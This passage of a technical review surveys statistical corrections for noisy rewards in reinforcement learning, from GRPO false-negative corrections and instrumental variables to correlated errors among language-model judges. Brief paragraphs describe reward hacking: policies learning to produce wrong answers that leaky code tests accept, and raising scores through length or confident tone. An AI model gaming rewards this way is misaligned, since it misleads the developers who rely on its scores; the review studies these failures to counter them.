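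Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. Suppose the checker rejects 400 of 1,000 answers, and the model rechecks 40 of them and finds 10 correct. Then about 100 of the 400 rejections are mistakes. If all 600 accepted answers are correct, the false-negative rate is about 100 ÷ 700, or 14%.

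In their experiments on maths problems, both corrections did better than uncorrected training, and the forward version learned faster and stayed more stable under heavy noise. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, training scored 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With the errors of real checkers, they report a gain of only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. About 10% of the rejected answers went to the small model.

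### Errors that differ between questions

Both corrections use average error rates, which can hide large differences between questions. If half of the reference answers are wrong, the average false-negative rate is about 50%, but the rate is close to 0% on questions with a correct reference and 100% on the others.

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on this kind of error. Half of the reference answers were the model's own mistakes, and they gave the correction the true noise rate. They also tried four other modified versions of GRPO, which limit updates differently or discard groups whose answers all earn the same reward. None of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every test, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct references.

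The earlier example of a wrong reference shows that the correction failed because it used the average error rate. When 40% of the model's wrong answers match the reference, J is −0.4. With this question's own error rates, the backward formula gives −1.5 to accepted answers and +1 to rejected ones, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they should. But the average rate gives a positive multiplier for every question, so the reward on this one remains higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A designer who knew which references were wrong could use the right multiplier, but could just as easily delete those references.

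Human errors gave the same result. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions that ask for a database query and corrected the 372 whose recorded queries were wrong. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original queries and on the corrected ones. With ordinary GRPO, the models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original queries. With the forward correction, the drop was 5.1 to 16.3 points, and one model scored much lower than it did without the correction.

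A fuller description of the noise, giving the probability that each right answer turns into each wrong one, could in principle help. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) notes that such methods need a fixed list of classes, while the possible answers to maths problems form an open set. Reducing every answer to right or wrong avoids this problem but discards information about which mistake the answer key contains.

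Errors that recur on the same answers can bias the corrected rewards even if every question has the same error rates. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes how tests for code accept the same wrong programs every time. In the earlier example, the corrected rewards of wrong answers averaged 0 because the checker accepted a random 10% of them. If it always accepts the same 10%, each of those earns 1.5 every time, while right answers average 1. Without the correction, the accepted wrong answers earn 1 and right answers average 0.7, so the policy gains by producing the accepted mistakes either way. Gupta and Joshi note that no study has tested either correction against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

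### Learning the noise during training

*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) describes a correction meant to work without knowing the noise in advance. The method divides the range of rewards into intervals and trains a network, the critic, to predict how likely the observed reward is to fall into each interval, given the situation, the action and the next situation. It then moves each observed reward to the interval to which the critic assigns the highest probability. A second version also estimates the number of intervals by training several critics and comparing their prediction errors.

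The method was tested on four simulated robots, with 10% to 70% of rewards moved at random into other intervals. Both versions scored within 5% of the best score in 44 of 48 settings, averaged over 50 runs each. The best rival method did so in 11. It replaces each reward with a prediction of the average observed reward, which reduces variance but doesn't remove bias.

The comparison also included the matrix inversion of Wang, Liu and Li. It did well on two of the four robots, but on the other two it did worse than PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, without any correction, even though the inversion was given the exact error probabilities. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the inversion corrects each reward separately and can't average over similar situations, and because it depends on a scaling factor that the user has to choose.

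With zero-mean, bell-shaped noise added to the reward, the critic scored 2% to 5% above plain PPO on three robots and slightly below it on the fourth. The theory predicts a small difference, since such noise doesn't bias the average reward. In another test, which replaced 10% to 40% of rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1, the critic scored 16% below PPO on one robot.

The method depends on the true reward being the most common one. In the tests it usually was, because the errors were spread over many intervals. If a checker accepts a certain kind of wrong answer 60% of the time, the most common reward for that answer is 1, and the critic would make the error every time. The critic also can't detect an error that never changes, because the observed reward is then completely predictable.

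### Regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation

Two other widely used statistical corrections rely on a known noise variance. Regression calibration replaces each noisy reading with the best prediction of the true value and then runs the usual analysis. In the running regression example, this multiplies every reading by 0.8 and recovers the true slope of 2.

Applying this correction to a distance reward means replacing each target T with 0.8T, which can do harm. If the noise is fresh and the reward is squared distance, a policy trained on the raw targets learns t, while one trained on the corrected targets learns 0.8t. With a single stored target, the correction reduces the average squared error from 1 to 0.8 for a policy that copies its targets, but the policy still undershoots by 20% on average.

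In simulation-extrapolation, the analyst deliberately adds more noise to the data, observes how the estimate changes, and extends the trend back to zero noise. In the running example, least squares gives a slope of 1.60 with the original noise, 1.33 with twice the noise variance, and 1.14 with three times the noise variance. A parabola through these three points gives 1.94 at zero variance, close to the true slope of 2, while a straight line through the first two gives 1.87. The analyst has to know the original noise variance to know how far back to extend the trend, and the result depends on the choice of curve.

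This procedure suits distance rewards because the designer controls the reward program and can easily add noise to its targets. It also works where deconvolution doesn't, as in the earlier example with s = v = 1 and an effort penalty. The noise there is as wide as the reward and moves the best output from 0.83t to 0.64t. Raising the noise variance to 2 and then 3 lowers the best output to 0.49t and then 0.38t. A parabola through the three values gives 0.83t at zero variance. The designer would need to train three policies, and the extrapolation multiplies any independent random error in their outputs by about 4.4. The designer also can't learn about a generator's recurring mistakes, such as a sixth finger, by adding random noise.

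No published study appears to use either method to correct the reward of a trained policy. The coding experiments by Rad and colleagues allow a rough check of simulation-extrapolation for right-or-wrong rewards, where extra flips lower J. Their model solved 13.4% of problems after training with J = 0 and 18.6% with J = 0.7. A straight line through these points predicts 20.8% at J = 1, the same result the model achieved after training with the clean checker. The exact match is partly luck, since the two runs with J = 0.3 fell 0.4 points above the line and 1.0 point below it. A developer could use such an estimate to judge how much a perfect checker would help, but the estimate doesn't produce the better policy.

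## Tests of corrections that use instruments or repeated targets

The corrections in this section can be used when a designer doesn't know the distribution of the target noise but can generate each target twice or find an instrument, which is a variable unrelated to the errors. They require errors that are independent of each other or of the instrument, which is hard to check. As before, results without a named source are new calculations.

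### Two draws of the target

Suppose the reward program draws two targets, T₁ and T₂, for the same output. Instead of squaring one distance, it multiplies the two:

reward = −(y − T₁)(y − T₂)

With d = y − t for the distance to the true target, and u₁ and u₂ for the two errors, the product is

(d − u₁)(d − u₂) = d² − d(u₁ + u₂) + u₁u₂

If the errors are independent and average to zero, the last two terms also average to zero. The expected reward is then −(y − t)², the same as with the true target. The ordinary squared distance has u² where the product has u₁u₂, and the average of u² is the noise variance. The product therefore removes the penalty for visiting situations with noisy targets, and the designer doesn't need to know the variance in any of them. In the earlier example of two ways to do a task, the product has the same effect as adding back a known variance.

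Averaging the two targets before squaring the distance would only halve the penalty. The two rewards differ by one term:

−(y − T₁)(y − T₂) = −(y − average target)² + (T₁ − T₂)² ÷ 4

On average, the last term cancels the remaining half of the penalty. If all the outputs in a GRPO group share the same two targets, the term is the same for all of them, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The correction works only when the program draws targets separately in the situations each output leads to.

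For Gaussian noise, the two-draw product has the same variance as the average of two ordinary squared-distance rewards, so the only drawback is needing a second target. But if the program stores the two targets and reuses them, the policy settles halfway between them. Other distance rewards are harder to correct. A reward of −(y − t)⁴ would need four independent draws, and no fixed number of draws gives an exact correction for an exponential or absolute-distance reward unless the designer knows more about the noise. No published experiment appears to train a policy on the two-draw product.

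### A second reading of a reward feature

A second measurement can also correct a reward model whose inputs are measured inaccurately. In the earlier example, the true reward was accuracy plus clarity, and noise in the reading of accuracy halved the learned weight on accuracy. If true accuracy and the noise both have variance 1, the formula for the weight divides by the variance of the reading, which is 2. Using a second reading with independent noise as the instrument replaces that divisor with the covariance of the two readings, which is 1, and the weight returns to 1.

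The same method works when the features are correlated. In the earlier example with answer length, the second reading serves as the instrument for accuracy, and length serves as its own instrument. This corrects the weight on accuracy from 0.43 to 1 and the weight on length from 0.29 to 0, and the policy recovers the 17% of the true reward that it had lost.

The correction makes the estimated weight less precise. With 10,000 ratings whose errors have variance 1, the standard error rises from about 0.009 to 0.02, which is small compared with a bias of 0.5. The corrected reward model also predicts ratings worse, which is a bigger practical problem. Leaving aside errors in the ratings, its average squared error on equally noisy test data is 1, compared with 0.5 for the attenuated model. A developer who picks the reward model with the lowest test error would therefore reject the corrected one,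 even though it leads to the better policy.

Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, use repeated responses in a related problem. A planner sets incentives, such as electricity prices, and learns people's preferences from how they respond. The responses are the inputs to the planner's regression, and unobserved disturbances affect them, so ordinary least squares is biased. The planner therefore issues the same incentive three times. The estimator multiplies features of the first response by features of the second, and the third response determines whether the observation is usable. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true preferences at the same rate as in the simpler case without disturbances. The planner doesn't need to know the noise variance, but the disturbances must be independent between repeats. They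 would not be independent if, for example, all three offers came during a week when a household was away.

### Reward errors that grow through retraining

Errors in a reward can also depend on the policy's own action. *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity*, by Jin Li, Ye Luo, Zigan Wang and Xiaowei Zhang, gives the example of a delivery platform that pays its riders bonuses. The true reward is

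θ × users × bonus − ½ × bonus²

where θ measures how well bonuses work. The best bonus is θ times the number of users, provided that today's bonus doesn't affect how many users there are later. But strong bonuses also lead riders to press customers for good ratings, so the measured reward is too high by an average of β × bonus².

The platform estimates θ from past data, sets its bonuses accordingly, collects new data and estimates θ again. If the current policy uses the value θ′, the next estimate comes out at θ + βθ′. Suppose the true θ is 0.25, β is 0.3, and the platform happens to start with the right policy. Its estimates are then 0.325, 0.348 and 0.354, and they approach

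θ ÷ (1 − β) = 0.25 ÷ 0.7 = 0.357

Jin Li and colleagues call the 0.107 gap "reinforcement bias". A single estimate made under the correct policy would be off by only 0.075, and retraining on the platform's own data adds the rest. The gap grows if bonuses also attract future users. With β = 0.5, it rises from 0.25 to 0.36 as this effect increases from zero to the largest value they tried.

A policy trained directly on the measured reward does worse than this platform. The measured reward averages 0.25 × users × bonus − 0.2 × bonus², which is highest when the bonus is 0.625 times the number of users. With one unit of users, the platform's bonus of 0.357 loses 18% of the best possible true reward, while a bonus of 0.625 gives a true reward of −0.04, which is worse than paying no bonus. Policy-gradient methods train directly on the measured reward, because they change the policy in whichever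 direction increases it.

A similar bias occurs in contextual bandits, where a learner's choices don't affect the situations it faces later. According to Jin Li and colleagues, a paper by Li and others (2021) found a "self-fulfilling bias" in bandits with biased rewards and corrected it with instruments. They also cite Nambiar and colleagues (2019), who used randomized price changes as instruments to learn a pricing policy when the seller's model of demand was wrong.

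### IV-Q-learning

To remove reinforcement bias, Jin Li and colleagues add an instrument to Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. In their version, the estimated value is a weighted sum of features, such as the bonus, its square, and the bonus times the number of users. Each update has four steps:

1. Record the situation, the action, the instrument, the measured reward and the next situation.
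2. Compute the surprise, which is the measured reward, plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, minus the current estimate.
3. Update a linear regression that predicts the features from the instrument.
4. Change the weights by a learning rate × the surprise × the *predicted* features.

Ordinary Q-learning skips the third step and multiplies the surprise by the actual features. Its weights settle, apart from random movement, when this product averages to zero. If the reward error is correlated with the features, that happens only at the wrong weights. The predicted features vary only with the instrument, which is unrelated to the error, so the error multiplied by them averages to zero and doesn't bias the weights.

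The instrument must meet the usual conditions, and it can affect the next situation only through the current situation and action. Earlier situations and actions can sometimes serve as instruments, but the further back they are, the less well they predict the current ones.

In the simulations, each action was the sum of two random parts. The reward error depended only on the second part, so the first was a valid instrument by construction. With a discount factor of 0.85, the learned actions were on average within 0.004 of the best ones, which ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.95 and data from a policy far from the best one, the average error rose to between 0.04 and 0.05, and nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the best action only 65% to 74% of the time. A second algorithm, which improves its policy while collecting data, kept coverage close to 95%. The tables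 don't include Q-learning without instruments, so they don't show how large the uncorrected bias would have been.

In the delivery example, unlike in the simulations, the error depends on the whole bonus, so anything that changes the bonus also changes the error, and no valid instrument exists. A platform with no reward errors and a lower true cost of bonuses would produce the same average rewards. If the delivery platform knows the true cost separately, it can vary the bonus for a given number of users and estimate θ and β without an instrument. Otherwise it needs a better measure of the reward.

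Jin Li and colleagues also applied IV-Q-learning to 5,666 cases of American companies buying back their own shares between 1996 and 2020. The measured reward was the unusual movement in the share price around earnings announcements, which reflects both real value and market mood. The instrument was based on whether a company would have narrowly missed analysts' profit forecasts without the buyback. Such companies have a strong reason to buy shares, because fewer shares mean higher earnings per share. A narrow miss is also largely luck. Under the learned policy, companies would buy back 3.4% of their market value on average, compared with the 1.5% they actually bought.

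The researchers treat this difference as reinforcement bias, but their theory compares the limit of uncorrected learning with the true optimum, while the study compares what managers did with a learned estimate. Managers may have had other reasons to buy less. A near miss may also move the share price in ways unrelated to the buyback, which would make the instrument invalid. The study shows that the algorithm can run on real data, but it doesn't test whether the correction improved the policy.

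### Instruments for preference reward models

Few papers propose using instruments in reward models trained on human preferences. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends them to counter reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score through features such as length, bullet points or a confident tone without giving people better answers. A developer might randomly ask a language model for long or short answers and use the request as the instrument for length. If the request changes nothing else about the answers, this estimates the effect of length itself on the ratings. In the example where length received a weight of 0.29 only because accuracy was badly measured, the estimate would correctly be zero.

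But if raters overrate long answers, the random request raises both length and ratings, so the estimate includes the raters' mistake. The delivery platform has the same problem. An instrument can remove a misleading correlation between length and quality, but not raters' real preference for length that the designer considers an error.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) studies another source of misleading correlations. In its data, people who ask certain types of question also judge the answers by a different standard, such as harmlessness instead of helpfulness. The problem disappears when the researchers assign question types to standards at random. For data without this randomization, they propose an adversarial training objective that regularizes the network's internal representation and does not use an instrument.

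No published experiment appears to use a second reading as an instrument in a preference reward model. The simple formula would also need changing for most such models, because they learn from comparisons between two answers. The probability that one answer wins is a nonlinear function of the difference in reward, and the standard instrumental-variable method fails for nonlinear relations, as Hausman warned. Work on the next application has produced several methods for such cases.

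### Value estimation

Reinforcement learning researchers first used instruments to estimate how good a policy is. The value of a situation equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next situation. A natural way to learn values from recorded data is to minimize the squared difference between the two sides of this equation. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation*, show that this regression is biased whenever the next situation is partly random. Each record contains one random next situation instead of the average over all possible ones, so its deviation from the average enters both the regression's input and its error term.

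In a small example of this effect, a program moves from a starting point to situation A or B with equal probability. A then gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, so the true values are 1 for A, 0 for B, and 0.5 for the starting point. Minimizing the squared error gives the starting point the correct value but sets A to 0.75 and B to 0.25. Moving these two values closer together reduces the error on the random first step by more than it increases the error at A and B. The squared error contains a variance term, much like the penalty for noisy targets in a distance reward.

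One remedy is to draw the next situation twice from the same starting point and multiply the two errors. Chen and colleagues trace the need for two independent samples to Baird (1995), and the calculation is the same as for two draws of a target. In the example, this remedy restores the values 1 and 0. A simulator can produce the second draw, but recorded data usually lack one because exactly the same state can't be recreated in the real world.

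Bradtke and Barto (1996) needed only a single draw of the next situation. They used the features of the current situation as the instrument, since these are unrelated to the randomness in which situation comes next. Their method, least-squares temporal difference learning, is still in use, although Chen and colleagues note that later work mostly ignored its connection with instruments.

A third remedy, fitted Q evaluation, doesn't use instruments. It holds the estimated value of the next situation fixed, adds it to the reward, and uses the sum as the regression outcome. After each fit, it updates the fixed values and repeats the regression. The randomness is then in the outcome, where it only reduces precision. Deep Q-networks also hold these values fixed between updates.

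Chen and colleagues first compared the methods on a chain of 100 situations, where a program moved one step right half the time and otherwise stayed put. With 100,000 recorded transitions, Bradtke and Barto's instrument method matched the true values, while the uncorrected regression was far off. Fitted Q evaluation reached the same answer as the instrument method but needed many rounds. The instrument method's advantage shrank with less data and disappeared when the recorded situations differed too much from those the policy would encounter. When the program always moved, the uncorrected regression was also unbiased.

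They then tested neural-network versions on harder tasks with added randomness. On three tasks with plenty of data from a policy close to the one they were evaluating, the best instrumental method, AGMM, was about as accurate as fitted Q evaluation. AGMM trains one network to estimate values and another to find any pattern left in the errors that the instrument can predict. A variant of fitted Q evaluation that predicts the whole distribution of returns was more accurate than both. Three of the six instrumental methods did badly. One of them has to model the next situation explicitly, and it failed completely at this on a game that describes each situation with 50 numbers.

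The ranking of the methods changed on seven tasks with data from many half-trained policies. No method was best on every task. The uncorrected regression was the most robust, with results that varied little between runs, but its median error was somewhat higher. Chen and colleagues explain that limited data, unfamiliar situations and difficult optimization can cause larger errors than the bias does. The uncorrected regression is also the easiest to optimize. A correction for target noise could fail to improve results for the same reasons, even if its algebra is right.

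### Past states as instruments in imitation

Noise that lasts for more than one step causes a similar problem when a policy learns by copying recorded actions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a drone pilot who tries to fly straight in a persistent wind. A gust from the left pushes the drone to the right and still affects its recorded heading a moment later. In the data, the pilot then appears to steer further right when the drone is already on the right, and a policy that copies this makes the swerving worse. More recordings don't help, because the same noise affects both the input and the outcome of the regression.

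Swamy and colleagues use an earlier state of the drone as the instrument, because it helps predict the current state but comes from before the gust. Their first algorithm, DoubIL, trains an ordinary imitation policy and runs it in a simulator to generate a new current state from each earlier one. It then trains a second policy on the simulated states and the recorded actions, which are no longer affected by the same gust. The second algorithm, ResiduIL, needs no simulator. Like AGMM, it trains one network to find errors that the earlier state can predict and another to remove them.

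The published version of DoubIL simulates one new state for each recorded action, which can introduce a smaller bias of its own. The simulated state differs at random from the state the pilot reacted to, so it acts as a noisy input. If the pilot follows a linear rule and the earlier state accounts for 90% of the variance of the current one, the second policy responds only 90% as strongly as it should. Simulating two independent states per action would make it possible to use the product correction from the start of this section.

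In tests on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated walking robots, both algorithms came closer to the expert's intended actions than plain imitation. On the walking robots, they nearly matched the expert's performance given enough data. The researchers had added noise that lasted exactly one extra step, so they knew how far back to look for a valid instrument. For longer-lasting noise, the algorithm has to use an older state, which predicts the current state less well. Swamy and colleagues found in a linear problem that the instrument weakened as the noise lasted longer, and they proved a performance guarantee that loosens accordingly. With enough data, researchers can also use the method to estimate the average noise in a given state from the difference between the plain and corrected policies there.

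Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, extend the approach to experts who know things the recordings leave out. An airline's pricing staff, for example, know about holidays and local events, but not about the fluctuating costs that also affect the final price. The learned policy infers what the expert knew from the whole history, and the part of the history from before the noise began serves as the instrument. The algorithm did better than earlier methods of this kind in simulated tasks. It needs an upper limit on how long the noise lasts, and Shao and colleagues confirm that a longer limit weakens the instrument.

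These results suggest that when robots follow noisy reference movements, a neighbouring frame could serve as an instrument for the current one if each frame has its own independent jitter. No earlier frame is a valid instrument if a retargeting program places the hand too low throughout a movement, because every frame then contains the same error.

### Errors that repeated measurements share

The errors in two draws from the same generator are only partly independent. Each error has a component that is the same in every draw, such as a sixth finger that an image model tends to add, and a component that changes between draws. The two-draw product removes the variance of the changing component but leaves the shared component. If the shared component averages 0.5, the policy still ends up 0.5 too high.

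Studies of language models as judges give an idea of how much models' errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine models on 1,000 items with known answers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges who would provide the same information is

number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

which comes to 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. About half of these shared mistakes consisted of wrongly choosing the label "contradiction", so the judges tended to be wrong in the same direction. Gupta and Joshi report that methods for combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. They cite another study in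 which combining votes helped more, but neither study trained a policy on the combined votes.

Using different models as judges helps somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

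These correlations are for right-or-wrong judgments, so they are only a rough guide to errors in numerical targets or features. If they applied to those errors too, the two-draw product would leave 39% of the variance penalty with two such closely related models and 24% with two different ones. In the accuracy example, a second reading would raise the halved weight to 1 ÷ 1.39 = 0.72 with the related models or 1 ÷ 1.24 = 0.81 with the different ones, rather than restoring it to 1. Even the weaker of these corrections would reduce the policy's loss of true reward from about 5% to about 1%. Correlated errors do much more damage when they have a consistent direction, as in the "contradiction" mistakes.

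A third equally scaled measurement allows a partial check of whether the errors are independent. If they are, every pair of measurements has the same covariance, equal to the variance of the true quantity. If the covariances differ, some of the measurements share errors. But an error common to all three raises every covariance equally, so this check cannot detect it. To find it, a developer needs trusted values for some of the outputs. With 400 of them, the developer can estimate the correlation between two models' errors to within about 0.1. The same sample also shows each model's average error, which repeated draws cannot reveal.
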